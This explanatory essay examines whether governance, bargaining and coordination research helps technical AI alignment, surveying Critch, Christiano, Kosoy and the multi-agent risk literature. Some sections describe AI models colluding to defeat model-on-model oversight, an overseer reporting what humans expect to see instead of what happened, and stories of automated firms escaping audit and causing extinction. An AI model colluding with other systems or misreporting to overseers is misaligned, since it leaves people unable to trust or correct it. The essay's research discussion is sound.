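# Does research on governance, bargaining and coordination help solve technical AI alignment?

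## The question and the concepts behind it

Technical AI alignment is research that aims to make an AI system try to do what its developers or users want. Researchers disagree about whether research on governance, bargaining and coordination helps with that work. Some think it helps, or that alignment is of limited use without it. Others think it mainly helps people deploy and regulate AI systems.

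A written exchange from November 2020 shows the disagreement. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, urged computer scientists to put more effort into problems that involve many people and many AI systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that improving institutions is one of the most important things anyone can do, but that the work "will most likely not look like AI research". Christiano was also surprised that they had ended up so far apart from what looked like similar starting points. Some of their disagreement comes from using terms differently.

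### Alignment, governance and coordination research

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, deliberately defined alignment narrowly. An AI system is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do, a property also called intent alignment. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant may misread an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys you apples because they believe you like them is still aligned, even if you would have preferred oranges. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a stock example of misalignment, a system that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. Critch uses the term impact alignment for a system that succeeds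 in doing what people want, whatever it was trying to do.

The narrow definition excludes the question of which goals are right, which Christiano treats as a separate problem. He expected many of the excluded problems to be less urgent and to need quite different techniques. Anyone who adopts the definition therefore places much of ethics and politics outside alignment before any argument about governance begins. The boundary is imprecise, though. Christiano concedes that nobody knows exactly how to apply "trying" to a machine learning system, and that "what the operator wants" is even harder to apply. He considers clarifying that second phrase part of the alignment problem.

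Some people use "alignment" much more broadly, for the whole project of developing and using AI in ways that fit human values. Critch thinks this project is already called AI governance, at least in democracies. He defines AI governance as identifying and enforcing norms for AI developers and for AI systems themselves. These norms may be set out in statutes, technical standards, company rules or agreements between states. He uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as the demand that AI be fair. It differs from consumer demand, which is customers' desire for products that work for them.

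Coordination research is the study of how several parties reach, or fail to reach, outcomes that are good for all of them. It includes game theory, bargaining theory, mechanism design and social choice theory. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the human has priority over the machine, and the core problems of cooperation "horizontal", because several parties have preferences that all count. Cooperation researchers take those preferences as given, whereas alignment researchers try to get the machine's preferences right. If alignment succeeds, the human and the machine share the same interests, which Dafoe and colleagues treat as an edge case of cooperation.

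### Counting the humans and the systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems. They label each situation by the number of humans, followed by the number of AI systems.

In single/single delegation, one person asks one email assistant to answer the morning's messages. In single/multi delegation, one person uses several systems. For example, a shopkeeper runs one program to order stock, another to set prices and a third to answer customers, and does not want the second to announce a sale on goods that the first has stopped buying. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) illustrates multi/single delegation with a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting commands. Multi/multi delegation occurs when self-driving cars with different owners meet in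 heavy traffic. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one car may let another cut across only if the other commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane.

Critch and Krueger say a company or ministry can count as one human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one, though they leave it as an open research question when that holds. They count AI systems as separate when their computing units are separate and each has far richer connections inside it than to the others. They prefer "delegation" to "alignment" as their general term because "alignment" becomes ambiguous when there are more people or systems. If ten people own ten systems, alignment could mean that each system serves its owner or that the ten systems together behave acceptably. By their account, much of the technical work on catastrophic AI risk up to 2020 dealt with the single/single case, and Critch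 argues that the other cases need preparation too.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A small example can explain most of its vocabulary. Suppose two companies are each about to release an AI model, and each can either test its model fully or rush it out. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the first company and then for the second.

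| | Second company tests | Second company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First company tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First company rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a player's full plan of action. In a game with one move, it is the choice to test or to rush. If the second company tests, the first gets 5 by rushing and 3 by testing. If the second company rushes, the first gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. The first company does better by rushing in both cases. The same is true for the second company, so both rush and get 1 each.

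That pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium: neither company gains by changing only its own strategy. It is also Pareto-inefficient, which means that some other outcome would make someone better off and no one worse off. Here, if both companies tested, they would get 3 each. Both can understand the table perfectly and still end up with 1. *Game Theory*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, uses this structure to explain why AI races may continue even when every participant agrees that racing risks catastrophe.

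The result assumes that the companies meet only once and that neither can make an enforceable promise. If they meet repeatedly, or can sign a contract that a court would uphold, better outcomes can become stable. The delegation argument is the claim that humans need not solve such problems themselves because aligned or very capable AI systems will do so for them.

Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests coincide, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. Most games have mixed motives, including the prisoner's dilemma, where both companies prefer 3 each to 1 each but each would like to rush while the other tests. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the great majority contain some common interest. Machine learning researchers have nonetheless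 paid a lot of attention to pure conflict, in chess, Go and two-player poker. Using a rough keyword method, Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

### Bargaining, mechanism design and social choice

Bargaining theory is the study of how parties divide the gains from an agreement and why they sometimes fail to reach one. The two companies might agree on joint testing but disagree over who pays for it. Each company's bargaining power depends on what it would get if the talks failed, which in the release game is 1. Efficiency alone does not determine which deal they reach. As Critch noted in 2017, a shared robot that served only one owner would be Pareto-optimal, because any improvement for the second owner would make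 the first worse off, but the second owner would be unlikely to agree to that arrangement.

Mechanism design works in the other direction, starting with a desired outcome and looking for rules that will produce it among self-interested parties with private information. A fine of 3 for rushing would change the release game. Rushing would then yield 2 against a company that tests and −2 against a company that rushes, so testing would be the better choice in both cases. But a fine works only if an inspector can tell who rushed. When the rule-maker can't see the relevant facts, the rules must give people a reason to be honest. Auctions are the standard example. Suppose the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 then does best to bid £100. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price, which a rival's bid sets, and might lose the painting when it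 would have sold for under £100. Bidding more would change the result only if it won the painting at a price above £100.

Economists study a closely related problem, called the principal-agent problem. It is the problem of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when theirs differ and you cannot fully observe them. The usual example is an employer and an employee, and alignment researchers often put a human in the employer's place and an AI system in the employee's.

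Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Voting is the familiar method, but it can fail to produce a clear winner even among three people. Suppose three flatmates vote on what their robot should cook. One ranks curry above pasta above soup, another pasta above soup above curry, and the last soup above curry above pasta. Two out of three prefer curry to pasta, two out of three prefer pasta to soup, and two out of three prefer soup to curry, so whichever dish the robot cooks, a majority would have preferred another. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a different approach, which is to give each person's satisfaction a numerical weight and choose whatever maximises the weighted total, though people can then disagree about the weights. Critch prefers to call the algorithmic side of this field computational social choice, and he counts mechanism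 design and algorithmic game theory as parts of it.

Critch closed his 2017 paper by remarking that bargaining theory and social choice theory both took shape during the Cold War, when people had strong reasons to understand how rival institutions might cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma also dates from the Cold War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the RAND Corporation pursued game theory for its possible use in global nuclear strategy. In early 1950, two RAND researchers, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

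Alignment theorists drew on these ideas early. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described teaching a robot human goals as a cooperative game in which both players want to satisfy the human but only the human knows what that involves. In a paper a year later, Critch considered the case of two owners who hold different beliefs.

### What "contributes to alignment" can mean

People who ask whether these fields contribute to alignment may have any of four things in mind.

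A field can supply a result without which an alignment method would lose its justification or part of its design. The UK government's AI Security Institute seeks such results in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. One item concerns a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that an employer who does not know everything an employee could do should offer a linear contract, in which pay rises in fixed proportion to output. The proof assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. Nobody can safely assume that about a capable AI system, so the institute poses an open problem of what arrangement would be best without the assumption.

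Sometimes alignment research gains only a concept or a problem from another field. Several proposals for overseeing AI systems have one model monitor another, and these may fail if the models collude. Economists have long studied collusion among firms. Alignment researchers who borrow the idea learn to ask in what sense two models must be independent before one can check the other, though they don't get a ready-made defence. UK AISI also lists that question as open.

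Knowledge of governance can also help a researcher choose better what to work on. Someone who expects lawmakers to require explanations of automated decisions may take up interpretability, the study of how to make a model's reasoning understandable to people. Governance would give the researcher a reason to develop interpretability techniques now, though the techniques themselves would come from machine learning.

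Governance can also supply time, money or demand for alignment work. A rule that delays a release gives alignment researchers more time. A legal duty to show that a system is safe gives companies a reason to pay for the work. Public funding is the clearest example. The Alignment Project, a fund supported by several governments, companies and philanthropies, stood at over £15 million when UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* appeared in August 2025, and UK AISI now puts it at over £27 million. In these cases the help comes from governance itself, and research on governance contributes only as far as it improves that governance.

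Much of the dispute comes from mixing these meanings. A sceptic who says that bargaining theory has done nothing for alignment usually means that no training method uses its theorems. A defender who answers that international agreements could give safety researchers years more to work is describing a different kind of help, so both may be right. People also differ on the goal. Critch's 2020 post is about existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction, and he holds that alignment alone will not secure it. One can accept that claim and still doubt that coordination research makes any single system easier to align.

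Contributing to a field is also different from studying it, so Critch scores each research area separately for how much new contributions would help existential safety and how much a safety-minded researcher would learn from studying it. The scores can differ because anyone may use a published result, including a company that wants to ship products sooner, while the person who studied the field decides where to apply what they learned. One of his examples is preference learning, which tries to infer what people want in a form that can guide a machine. He expects new work in it to go mostly into products and advertising, but he still recommends it as moderately useful study for people who worry about extinction.

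## The case that alignment is incomplete without coordination research

People who hold this view agree that making one AI system serve one person is hard and useful. But they expect that success would very quickly involve more people and more AI systems, and a method for aligning one system with one user does not settle how all of them will get along.

### From one system to many

ARCHES focuses on human extinction because Critch and Krueger found it easier to define and agree on than a wider class of catastrophes. Their main worry is "prepotent" AI, technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop even if they all agreed to. It would not have to be cleverer than people in general. A virus can kill a far more complicated organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Humans need oxygen, liquid water and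 a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that most large changes to the planet would kill us unless somebody took care to prevent it.

Critch and Krueger predict that soon after anyone can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will be incentives for more people to share control of it and for more such systems to exist. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a company builds a very powerful system that reliably does what the company wants. Outsiders will try to buy it or share control of it, because so much depends on how it behaves. The founders may disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. The company can make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to build their own version once they see what is possible.

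Danger can then arise even if no single team has built a dangerous system. In one of their examples, Group A runs an AI system that manages an online machine learning service. The system lacks one key ability it would need to be prepotent. Group B publishes an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system finds it and uses it to gain that ability. Nobody has worked on making the combination safe, because nobody planned it. Some members of both groups might even see the problem coming and carry on, since each group still has reasons to improve its own product.

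Critch and Krueger don't claim to know whether people would cope. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and share prices plunged. They can also point to the First World War, in which commanders had machine guns and mustard gas but had not adapted their tactics to them. Critch and Krueger conclude, as a value judgement, that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the results. Someone could accept that and still give most of their effort to single/single alignment, since the argument doesn't specify how to divide effort between the two.

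### Critch's stronger claim

Critch went further five months later, in a November 2020 post. About half of his motivation for writing it was his concern that progress on single/single alignment is inadequate for existential safety. Earlier AI researchers saw their work on more capable systems as a step towards safe and useful products, and many in the field later decided that they had thought too little about its place in society. Critch believes that alignment researchers are now making the same mistake about alignment. He had a similar worry in 2011, when he became convinced that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work. In 2020 he expected alignment to take off and create a need for what he called "AI civility" work.

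Critch also argued that new alignment research is generally unhelpful to existential safety, because companies can release powerful systems sooner if the systems do what users want, and this leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about them. The argument depends on how companies decide when to release a product. In the comments, Critch confirmed that he pictures companies releasing a product once it is reliable enough, so better methods would bring the release forward without making the product much more reliable. Christiano thinks companies weigh reliability against other qualities, so better methods would also make the released products more reliable. Neither offered data on actual releases.

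Critch describes two ways in which many alignment researchers hope to reduce existential risk. The first is to treat aligning one system as a model for aligning the effects of AI on the whole world. He objects that this leaves out interactions among many agents, where he expects the hardest risks to arise. The second is to use an aligned system directly to make the world safer, which he regards as essentially a plan to take over the world.

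In the post, Critch forecasts what he calls the "alignment revolution". He expects that once companies can make very powerful systems that serve individual users, they will come under pressure to sell them, so the systems will spread widely. Society will become harder to understand, and the economy harder to hold to account. Events will also move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms will have to monitor other algorithms, and somebody will have to decide which principles they should obey. Critch calls a broadly acceptable set of such principles an algorithmic social contract, and thinks that computational social choice is the most mature field for working on it, though far from ready. He calls leaving these questions to future AI systems "a terrible idea", because people who had not studied the questions would be poorly placed to check the answers.

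A calculation elsewhere in the post shows why he cares so much about scale. Suppose people carry out an AI operation a million times, and any one of those operations could cause a disaster. If each is safe with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* to the power of one million. For that chance to reach even 55 per cent, *p* must be about 99.99994 per cent. A company might be delighted with a product that failed once in 100,000 uses, but that product would fail about ten times in a million uses. Independence is a strong assumption, because copies of the same model may well succeed or fail together.

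Critch recommends only some kinds of research on many agents. He rated the helpfulness of new contributions to computational social choice at 7 out of 10, but gave only 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error while interacting. He expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and he worries that machines that cooperate well could do so at the expense of humans. He gave preference learning 1 and interpretability 8, although he classes interpretability as single/single work. He therefore favors research that he thinks will help society oversee AI over research that he thinks will mostly speed up its release.

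### Systems that fit into society

Two countries could share a river, each with an AI system that controls its dams and reliably does what its government wants. If neither government could tell what the other's system was planning, both would have reason to prepare for the worst. Making either system follow its own government's wishes more closely would not reassure the other side.

Critch argues more generally that giving everyone a system that serves them increases what each person can do but does not automatically make society healthier, and may hasten a destructive outcome. He wants AI systems to be aligned with society as well, meaning that they should fit into it, which requires a certain structure as well as a certain goal. A system should be transparent and legibly beneficial and fair, so that other people can see that it is doing good and treating them fairly. Without these features,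 he expects people to fight over what the system is doing and whether it is fair, and he thinks such conflict raises existential risk.

One could reply that a sufficiently well-aligned system could redesign itself to be more transparent if its user would be better off with a system that other people trust. Critch accepts that this might happen, but he doesn't want to build systems that are incompatible with society and then hope that they change. He thinks systems need to be compatible with society from the start to bring existential risk down to a level such as 3 or 1 per cent. He also says that the largest share of his probability of existential failure comes from problems other than individual systems having the wrong objective. He bases these estimates on personal judgement, not on a model.

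Critch's concern is also partly legal. Courts can define and punish harm more easily when there is a responsible party. When two systems harm outsiders through their interaction, Critch expects the harm to be harder both to prevent and to deal with afterwards. His next post describes an extreme version of this problem.

### A catastrophe with no single culprit

On 31 March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powers exist side by side. The piece contains several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction but no single person, company or AI system is the cause. The main story is called the Production Web.

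1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate make decisions and deals faster. The others fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and other sectors begin trading mainly with one another. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside this web. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of them.
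4. Each company is roughly trying to maximise production in its sector. Its real objectives, however, lie in a large and opaque network of parameters, left over from training in the early days of the software. Human banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records that they would need for an audit.
5. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, so nobody can make a good legal case against the companies, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.
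6. People finally realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer live.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries must loosen their own rules or lose influence.

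He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a process among many agents that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, says that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such cases more than the actions of particular firms do.

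Suppose the owners of one construction company in the story become alarmed and bring back human managers. The company now takes longer to make deals, so its customers go to faster rivals. It shrinks, and the web continues without it. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop because it keeps correcting departures from the general trend. He suspects that aligning or shutting down one company might even be harder than changing the conditions in which they all compete. Similarly, it can be easier to talk the whole group of friends out of the restaurant than just one of them.

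He still wants both kinds of intervention. One would give all the agents strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. The other would reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business, which he treats as a mechanism design problem. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply regulatory solutions because a process of that kind could protect society just as robustly.

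The companies in the Production Web have objectives that conflict with human survival, so the story does not cleanly test whether alignment is enough. Misalignment partly causes the disaster, which is why Christiano thinks good single/single alignment would basically prevent it. A shorter story in the same post, about a "flash war", supports Critch's argument better. Two countries build systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final decision makes no difference if their orders are to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make the accident less likely, but the policy of answering a threat with a bigger threat is also part of the cause. Neither detection system needs a goal that its government would reject. Both stories are invented, so they can show how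 a disaster might happen but not how likely it is.

Critch later extended the argument from competition to misuse. An AI system that obeys its user can help write the code for an unsafe one, and a truthful system can answer the user's technical questions. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models and so build the next ones faster. He concludes that no technical advance in alignment is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. He therefore wants technical researchers to work out explicitly how people will apply their ideas. The argument does not show that alignment research does more harm than good. Almost any useful tool can be misused, and Critch says that faster AI development could sometimes make people safer.

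### Kosoy's three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, restated Critch's 2020 argument in a form that is easier to test. She distinguishes progress in AI capability from progress in "atomic" alignment, the ability to align one system with one user, and "social" alignment, the ability to align all AI systems, taken together, with society. In her account, the outcome depends on which kinds of alignment keep pace with capability.

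| Outcome | Atomic alignment keeps up | Social alignment keeps up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No matter | AI serves no user, and the future contains almost nothing that people value |
| B | Yes | No | AI serves a small minority, who gain absolute power and abuse it; factions may also go to war |
| C | Yes | Yes | AI serves society as a whole |

Kosoy ranks C above B and B above A, although she can imagine versions of B that are worse than A. Researchers can't decide what to work on from this ranking alone. Social alignment deserves priority if atomic alignment is likely to be solved in time anyway. It also deserves more effort if B would be terrible for everyone outside the elite, since avoiding A would then achieve much less. The case for social alignment is weaker if atomic alignment is the harder problem and solving it would make social alignment fairly easy. It is weaker still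 if progress on social alignment has to wait for some milestone in atomic alignment. For example, another commenter, Nisan, suggested that a system that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third may first have to be good at doing what any one person wants.

Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus, and asked for more detailed arguments about these conditions. She later added that much depends on how cheaply people can build powerful AI. If only one project can afford it, whoever controls that project has all the power. Outcome C then requires a system that is democratic by design, or very secure control over access to it. If there are many powerful systems but far fewer than there are people, she expects a free market to lead to B and thinks regulation may be the only remedy. If personal systems together have at least as much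 power as those of companies and governments, society could manage without aligning any one system to many users, but the systems would still have to coordinate well. She thinks very capable systems might do this automatically, though this isn't guaranteed, and that it might be better for them to coordinate badly if atomic alignment is flawed.

Her outcomes do not quite cover Critch's main fear, because a minority gets what it wants in outcome B, while nobody does in the Production Web and even the shareholders die.

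### Cooperative AI and multi-agent risks

Dafoe and colleagues make a more modest claim. In 2020 they proposed the field of Cooperative AI, which would use AI research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They present it as an opportunity, and as a bet that certain research communities would gain from talking to each other. They also want to keep it separate from "aligned AI", so that the term does not become vague. One can therefore support their programme without believing that alignment is inadequate.

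Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. For example, a self-driving car waiting for a parking space may block the cars behind it. Those cars need to understand what it is trying to do, and it needs some way to tell them why it has stopped. It would let them pass if they could commit to not taking the space. Across a whole city, an institution such as congestion pricing might make most drivers better off. Dafoe and colleagues see the same kinds of problem in preparing for pandemics, where countries may hide an outbreak or break a promise to share supplies. They also warn that their own field could cause harm, because people can use cooperation to exclude others, and some of the abilities that make promises credible also make threats credible.

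*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), written by a group led by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one of the paper's tests, models trained on the American and Indian conventions for making way for an ambulance failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach a Pareto-inefficient outcome. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, but if everyone's assistant did this, nobody could rely on finding a table. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high.

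Progress in AI may affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because agents with the wrong incentives would become better at acting on them.

They write that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives "may end up producing arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". They base this claim on earlier theoretical work, including ARCHES, and it concerns what is possible, not what usually happens. They also accept that aligned agents can do less to help when the people behind them have completely opposed aims, though they think such cases are rare. Their study does not cover how to align a single system.

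Governments have also begun to take an interest. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which follows an earlier study of how to analyse these risks.

### Which claims concern alignment itself

If alignment means that a system is trying to do what its operator wants, most of these arguments are about safety more broadly. By this definition, the restaurant assistant is aligned, and so is an obedient coding assistant that helps someone build a dangerous AI system. The multiplicity thesis explicitly assumes a system that already serves its owner. These arguments are reasons to study coordination alongside alignment, but not evidence that coordination research would help anyone align a system.

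One claim by Hammond and colleagues does bear directly on alignment. They argue that collusion would defeat methods that use one model to check another. For example, an overseer model might get better results by reporting what a human expects to see than by reporting what the other model did. They found very few studies of how well these methods withstand collusion. If collusion is a serious threat, knowing when agents collude is part of knowing whether an alignment method works.

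When a system has several operators who disagree, "what the operator wants" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how to combine their wishes. How to combine them is the subject of social choice theory, but it is also a question about alignment itself. Critch's demand for transparency also falls partly within alignment, because transparency can help developers check what a system is trying to do, although he wants it mainly so that the rest of society can trust the system.

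The answer also depends on how alignment is defined. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger let alignment include behaving well by the values of an institution or of humanity as a whole. Alignment in that sense requires some way of dealing with many people's interests. On the narrower definition, the case for coordination research as a contribution to alignment rests mainly on collusion between models and on systems with more than one operator.

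## The case that coordination research mainly serves deployment and policy

People can doubt that coordination research helps with alignment and still think institutions matter. Christiano counts improving them among the most valuable things anyone can do. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, expects disaster if developers ignore good safety practices. Both hold that better institutions would leave a technical problem unsolved. Sceptics therefore argue that research on bargaining and governance may help people decide who builds AI systems, when to release them and what to use them for, but does little to make a system try to do what its operator wants.

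### Dividing the problem

What an AI system is trying to do is a fact about that system and its training, and neither a treaty nor a theorem about bargaining supplies a method for training an aligned one. A person alone on an island with one powerful AI system would have nobody to bargain with and no treaty to sign, but the system might still try to do something its owner didn't want. Even if every government agreed to allow only aligned systems and enforced the agreement perfectly, engineers would still need to know how to train such a system, and inspectors would need to know how to recognise one.

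Waiting for more capable systems may not solve alignment either. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) accepted that AI systems may become more competent with time, but expected alignment to remain a separate challenge.

Christiano also warns, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, against assuming that a system's motive matches the objective it was trained on. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. This possible mismatch is a problem for taking alignment methods directly from mechanism design, because a mechanism designer writes rules for people who already have goals. A developer could write ideal rules into a training objective and still end up with a system that is trying to do something else.

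Christiano says this division of the problem leaves a lot out. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he explained that his estimate of about a 10 per cent risk from misalignment excluded most of what people normally worry about with AI. It covered only cases in which people try to build a system that does what they want and the system isn't even trying to do it. On AXRP, he discussed a future nuclear war in a world that AI systems largely run. He sees that as a problem for "the civilization that we become", and not really one for people today to solve, though he said one could call it an AI risk, much as one could call nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution.

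Byrnes defended the division in 2025, in reply to a post by the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. Casper had argued that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems and people, and if whoever controls the AI is reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities as its users wish. The danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. Casper wanted the AI safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness.

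Byrnes agreed that these things matter but objected to treating them as an alternative to technical work. He expects that if nobody solves the technical problem, people will end up with a recipe for increasingly powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. Using the recipe would be very profitable, and more and more people would have it. He thinks humanity can avoid extinction only by never building superintelligent AI, or by both working out adequate safety practices and making sure developers follow them. All of these look very hard to him.

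Byrnes draws an analogy to research on dangerous viruses. Some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses without the strictest precautions, called BSL-4, but inventing those precautions was still worthwhile. Byrnes wants one group of people to make BSL-4 technology cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to use it, and a third to argue against doing such research at all while its risks outweigh its benefits.

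The engineers in this analogy make the campaigners' job easier, because a laboratory has less reason to refuse cheap equipment. Similarly, if researchers reduce what Christiano calls the "alignment tax", which is what a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system, regulators have less resistance to overcome. The campaigners might well help the engineers get funding, but it is harder to see how they would help design an air filter.

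Casper replied that he had never said alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He thinks people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment, and that a catastrophe would probably come from someone who wasn't following the best practices of the time. Byrnes expects future AI to differ from current AI in ways that make alignment much harder, so the two disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If Casper is right, institutions deserve more attention because alignment needs less help, but that doesn't show that research on institutions helps people align systems.

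Some coordination research may still bear on technical alignment, even if it mainly serves deployment and policy. Treaties can't replace training methods, but researchers might use game theory to design those methods, and someone still has to decide whose wishes count when a system has several operators.

### What existing institutions could do

In the comments on Critch's 2020 post, Christiano described two ordinary ways for a society to use single/single alignment once it works. First, an organisation could take the place of the individual user. People already know how to form companies and governments, which could direct an aligned system much as they direct their staff. For instance, the elected committee that oversees a housing co-operative's accountant could also oversee its AI system. Second, systems that represent individual people could deal with one another in markets or take part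 in democracies. Neither arrangement obviously needs a new theory of many humans and many machines.

Critch had warned that society would become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano suggested working on AI systems that can represent people's interests in understanding and influencing society, and said this looks like single/single alignment again. Critch replied that AI systems must also fit into society. Christiano accepted that many important problems would remain after alignment, but wanted to know which of them technical research could address.

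He asked Kosoy a similar question about her outcome B, in which AI serves a small minority. Why would a group that gains far more power than everyone else use a technique for sharing it? Kosoy replied that a society with only a few powerful systems would have technical problems as well as political ones. Anyone who hijacked the interface to one of those systems would gain enormous power. Somebody would also have to combine everyone's preferences by hand, and a powerful system might magnify any mistake. She therefore favoured systems that are democratic by design, though she agreed that politicians would have to be persuaded to adopt them. Christiano thought this was an unlikely route to a good outcome. He thought that even if governments controlled aligned AI, replacing the state with an AI-run procedure for adding up preferences would probably be undesirable.

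Christiano recommended two other kinds of work. One is improving institutions directly, in anticipation of AI. The other is making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society, and he ranks this work among the most important research after alignment. He doubts that computer scientists are the best people to do either.

Another commenter, Koen Holtman, gave the example of a medical equipment company where he used to work. Such companies must document every step of development and quality assurance, including for equipment that contains AI. A regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market if the process is not good enough. Holtman argued that governments could require the same of companies that build other powerful AI systems, without any advance in interpretability or fairness research.

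Critch argues for involving computer scientists because lawmakers usually hesitate to demand something that looks technically impossible. A company can more easily claim that nobody could comply with a law if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they are one year away. Researchers who start on a solution early can therefore make a future law look reasonable. Critch calls this legitimising a governance demand, and considers it the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. A third commenter, Sammy Martin, added that experiments on learning agents might reveal a harmful form of coordination that a specific new regulation could prevent. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to assume that AI needs only the same improvements as governance in general.

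Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted much of this but drew a different conclusion. He expects most governance demands to take the form "make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase. Suppose a law forbids a chatbot from deceiving people into thinking it is human. The developer has to work out which replies would break the rule, train the system to avoid them, and check that it still avoids them in unfamiliar situations. The training is very close to preference learning, and the checking belongs to robustness research, which studies whether a system keeps working when conditions change. Critch had rated both areas 1 out of 10 for helpfulness.

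Shah's example supports the sceptics about which field helps the other, because the law sets a target that developers need methods from alignment and machine learning to reach. Critch's argument is still a good reason for some technical researchers to consider future laws when they choose a project. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, cautioned that researchers should be selective about those laws, since established companies can "capture" a regulator and get rules that mainly keep out competitors.

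### Christiano's reply to the Production Web

Christiano argued in the comments on Critch's 2021 post that good single/single alignment would basically prevent the Production Web. He asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if its systems were trying to benefit its shareholders. An aligned company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But its shareholders need food and oxygen, so a system trying to help them would work to secure both. If an automated chief executive could see a catastrophe coming, it could also explain the situation to the board.

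Critch replied that the board might have given up those conversations. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to manage without them. The system may warn that its decisions will follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so each company can lose a little at a time without anyone choosing the final result. He concludes that an extra researcher would do more good by working on how the boards could bargain.

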